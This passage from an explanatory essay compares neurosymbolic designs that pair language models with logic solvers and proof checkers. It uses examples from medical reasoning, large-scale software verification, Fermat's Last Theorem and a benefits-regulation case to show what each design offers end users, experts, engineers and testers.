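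Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Δ1-LLM*, give a medical example that shows the danger, although they present it as a success. The input is three rules of thumb: infected patients tend to have a high white-cell count, patients with a high count often have a fever, and patients with both an infection and a fever typically need antibiotics. A model picks out four statements: infection, high count, fever and antibiotics needed. The symbolic part then builds five clauses:

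1. The patient has an infection.
2. If there is an infection, the count is high.
3. If both are true, there is a fever.
4. If all three are true, the patient needs antibiotics.
5. The four statements are not all true.

The proof that these clauses contradict one another is correct, but the source text contains nothing like clause 5. The program adds such a clause regardless of the subject, because its method is to construct contradictions. Without that clause there is no conflict, since a patient can have all four. The language model nevertheless generates an explanation in which the need for antibiotics "cannot coexist consistently with all prior diagnostic relations" and the treatment rule is in tension with the assumptions behind it. A doctor who read only this explanation might start to correct medical rules that are already consistent.

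Rudin objects to explaining opaque models because nobody can tell where the explanation departs from the model. In this design, people can tell by comparing the explanation with the proof. Ana won't read the proof, but a tester can check a sample of letters against their proofs. The office could also avoid the problem by using templates. Allen and colleagues note that templates take manual work for each type of statement, while letting a model write the text can introduce further errors. For four rules, four sentences approved by the benefits lawyer would take little work and be safer than text written by a model.

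### A model searches and a checker accepts only valid proofs

In the fourth design, the model looks for a proof and a small program checks it. The model's search can be completely opaque without making the result less certain. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

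Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest example so far. In a project with the verification company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026), which nobody will read or need to read.

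Somebody still needs to read what the proofs establish. The libraries already had fuzz tests, and Claude turned 239 of these into statements about every input below a size limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the limit is 64 MB, and the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers wrote into the code). The guarantee also assumes that the proofs' model of the chip and operating system is accurate.

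That is far more than any number of test runs could show, but it doesn't prove that the libraries compute the right results. A benefits program containing R3 could pass the same kind of proof, because it refuses Ana without crashing.

Some formal statements are much harder to check than others. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude completed the first full computer-checked proof of the theorem in September 2026. The proof took 11 days and 13 million lines, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A mathematician can quickly compare that with the formal version. A formal statement that a program applies a benefits regulation correctly would have to contain the whole regulation, including its exemptions.

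Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes that people define one program per type of task to generate the specifications, so they don't have to write or review a specification for every piece of code. This works well when the same property matters everywhere, such as never crashing, or when a translated program has to behave like the original. It's less help with regulations, since each has its own content and exemptions.

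Another option is to have a model translate the formal statement back into English so that somebody can compare it with what they meant. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a test of this on model-written statements in Lean. Translating back into English scored 0.65 on F1, while a model shown the original and the formal version side by side scored 0.85. Both methods make enough errors that a person who knows the subject still has a lot to check.

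### Logic inside the network

All four designs keep the solver separate from the neural network, but engineers can also build logic into the network itself. Chen (2025) compared the two approaches in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* by building one system of each kind.

In Chen's logical network, each unit learns to act as one of 16 logic gates, such as "A and B" or "A or B". Anyone can look up which gate a unit has become. But the network for a small breast cancer dataset has 640 units, and Chen concedes that a person can't interpret a line of reasoning that long. Very long lists of rules have the same problem, even when each rule is clear on its own.

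The other system has a language model write premises, translates them into logic and passes them to a solver. Chen found this more interpretable, and it keeps the model's general knowledge. On yes-or-no questions it was 54.5% accurate, against 60.6% for an ordinary chain of thought from the same model. Forcing the translation to follow the solver's grammar cut the share of questions left unanswered from 17.8% to 1.5%, so most of the remaining gap came from translations that ran but had the wrong meaning. For example, one premise might use "1519" and another "16th century", which the solver couldn't compare. The language models were small and are now very old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

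Chen accepts that the premises and their translation come from an opaque process, but argues that this isn't a fundamental problem, because people judge a human argument by whether its premises support its conclusion, without asking how the speaker's brain retrieved them. That standard is fair for a lawyer who reads the premises and knows the subject, but it is less useful to Ana, who can't tell that a premise is missing, or to an engineer who has to stop the model from making the same mistake with the next file.

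### What each design gives each group

| Design | Where the opaque step is | End users | Domain experts | System engineers | Testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model translates, a solver answers | From text to logic | A short derivation that looks sound even if the translation is wrong | Written rules and facts to compare with the regulation and the file | A clear split between faulty translation and faulty rules, but no cause for a mistranslation | Reliable inference, so they can concentrate on varied wordings and unusual files |
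| A solver checks the model's steps | The model's choice of steps, and the translation of each one | Fewer invalid reasons, but no protection against omitted ones | A list of failed steps to review first | The place where the reasoning failed, sometimes with a counterexample | A measure of validity across thousands of cases, but not of faithfulness |
| A solver reasons, a model explains | From proof to plain words | The most readable account, which may misstate the proof | The proof itself, which they should read instead of the explanation | An exact trace for repairs | A proof to compare each explanation with |
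| A model searches, a checker accepts | The search, which can't make an invalid proof pass | A guarantee about the stated property only | A formal statement to compare with what people intended | Certainty about that property, and bugs that come to light during the attempt | Coverage of every input within the limits, if the statement and assumptions are right |
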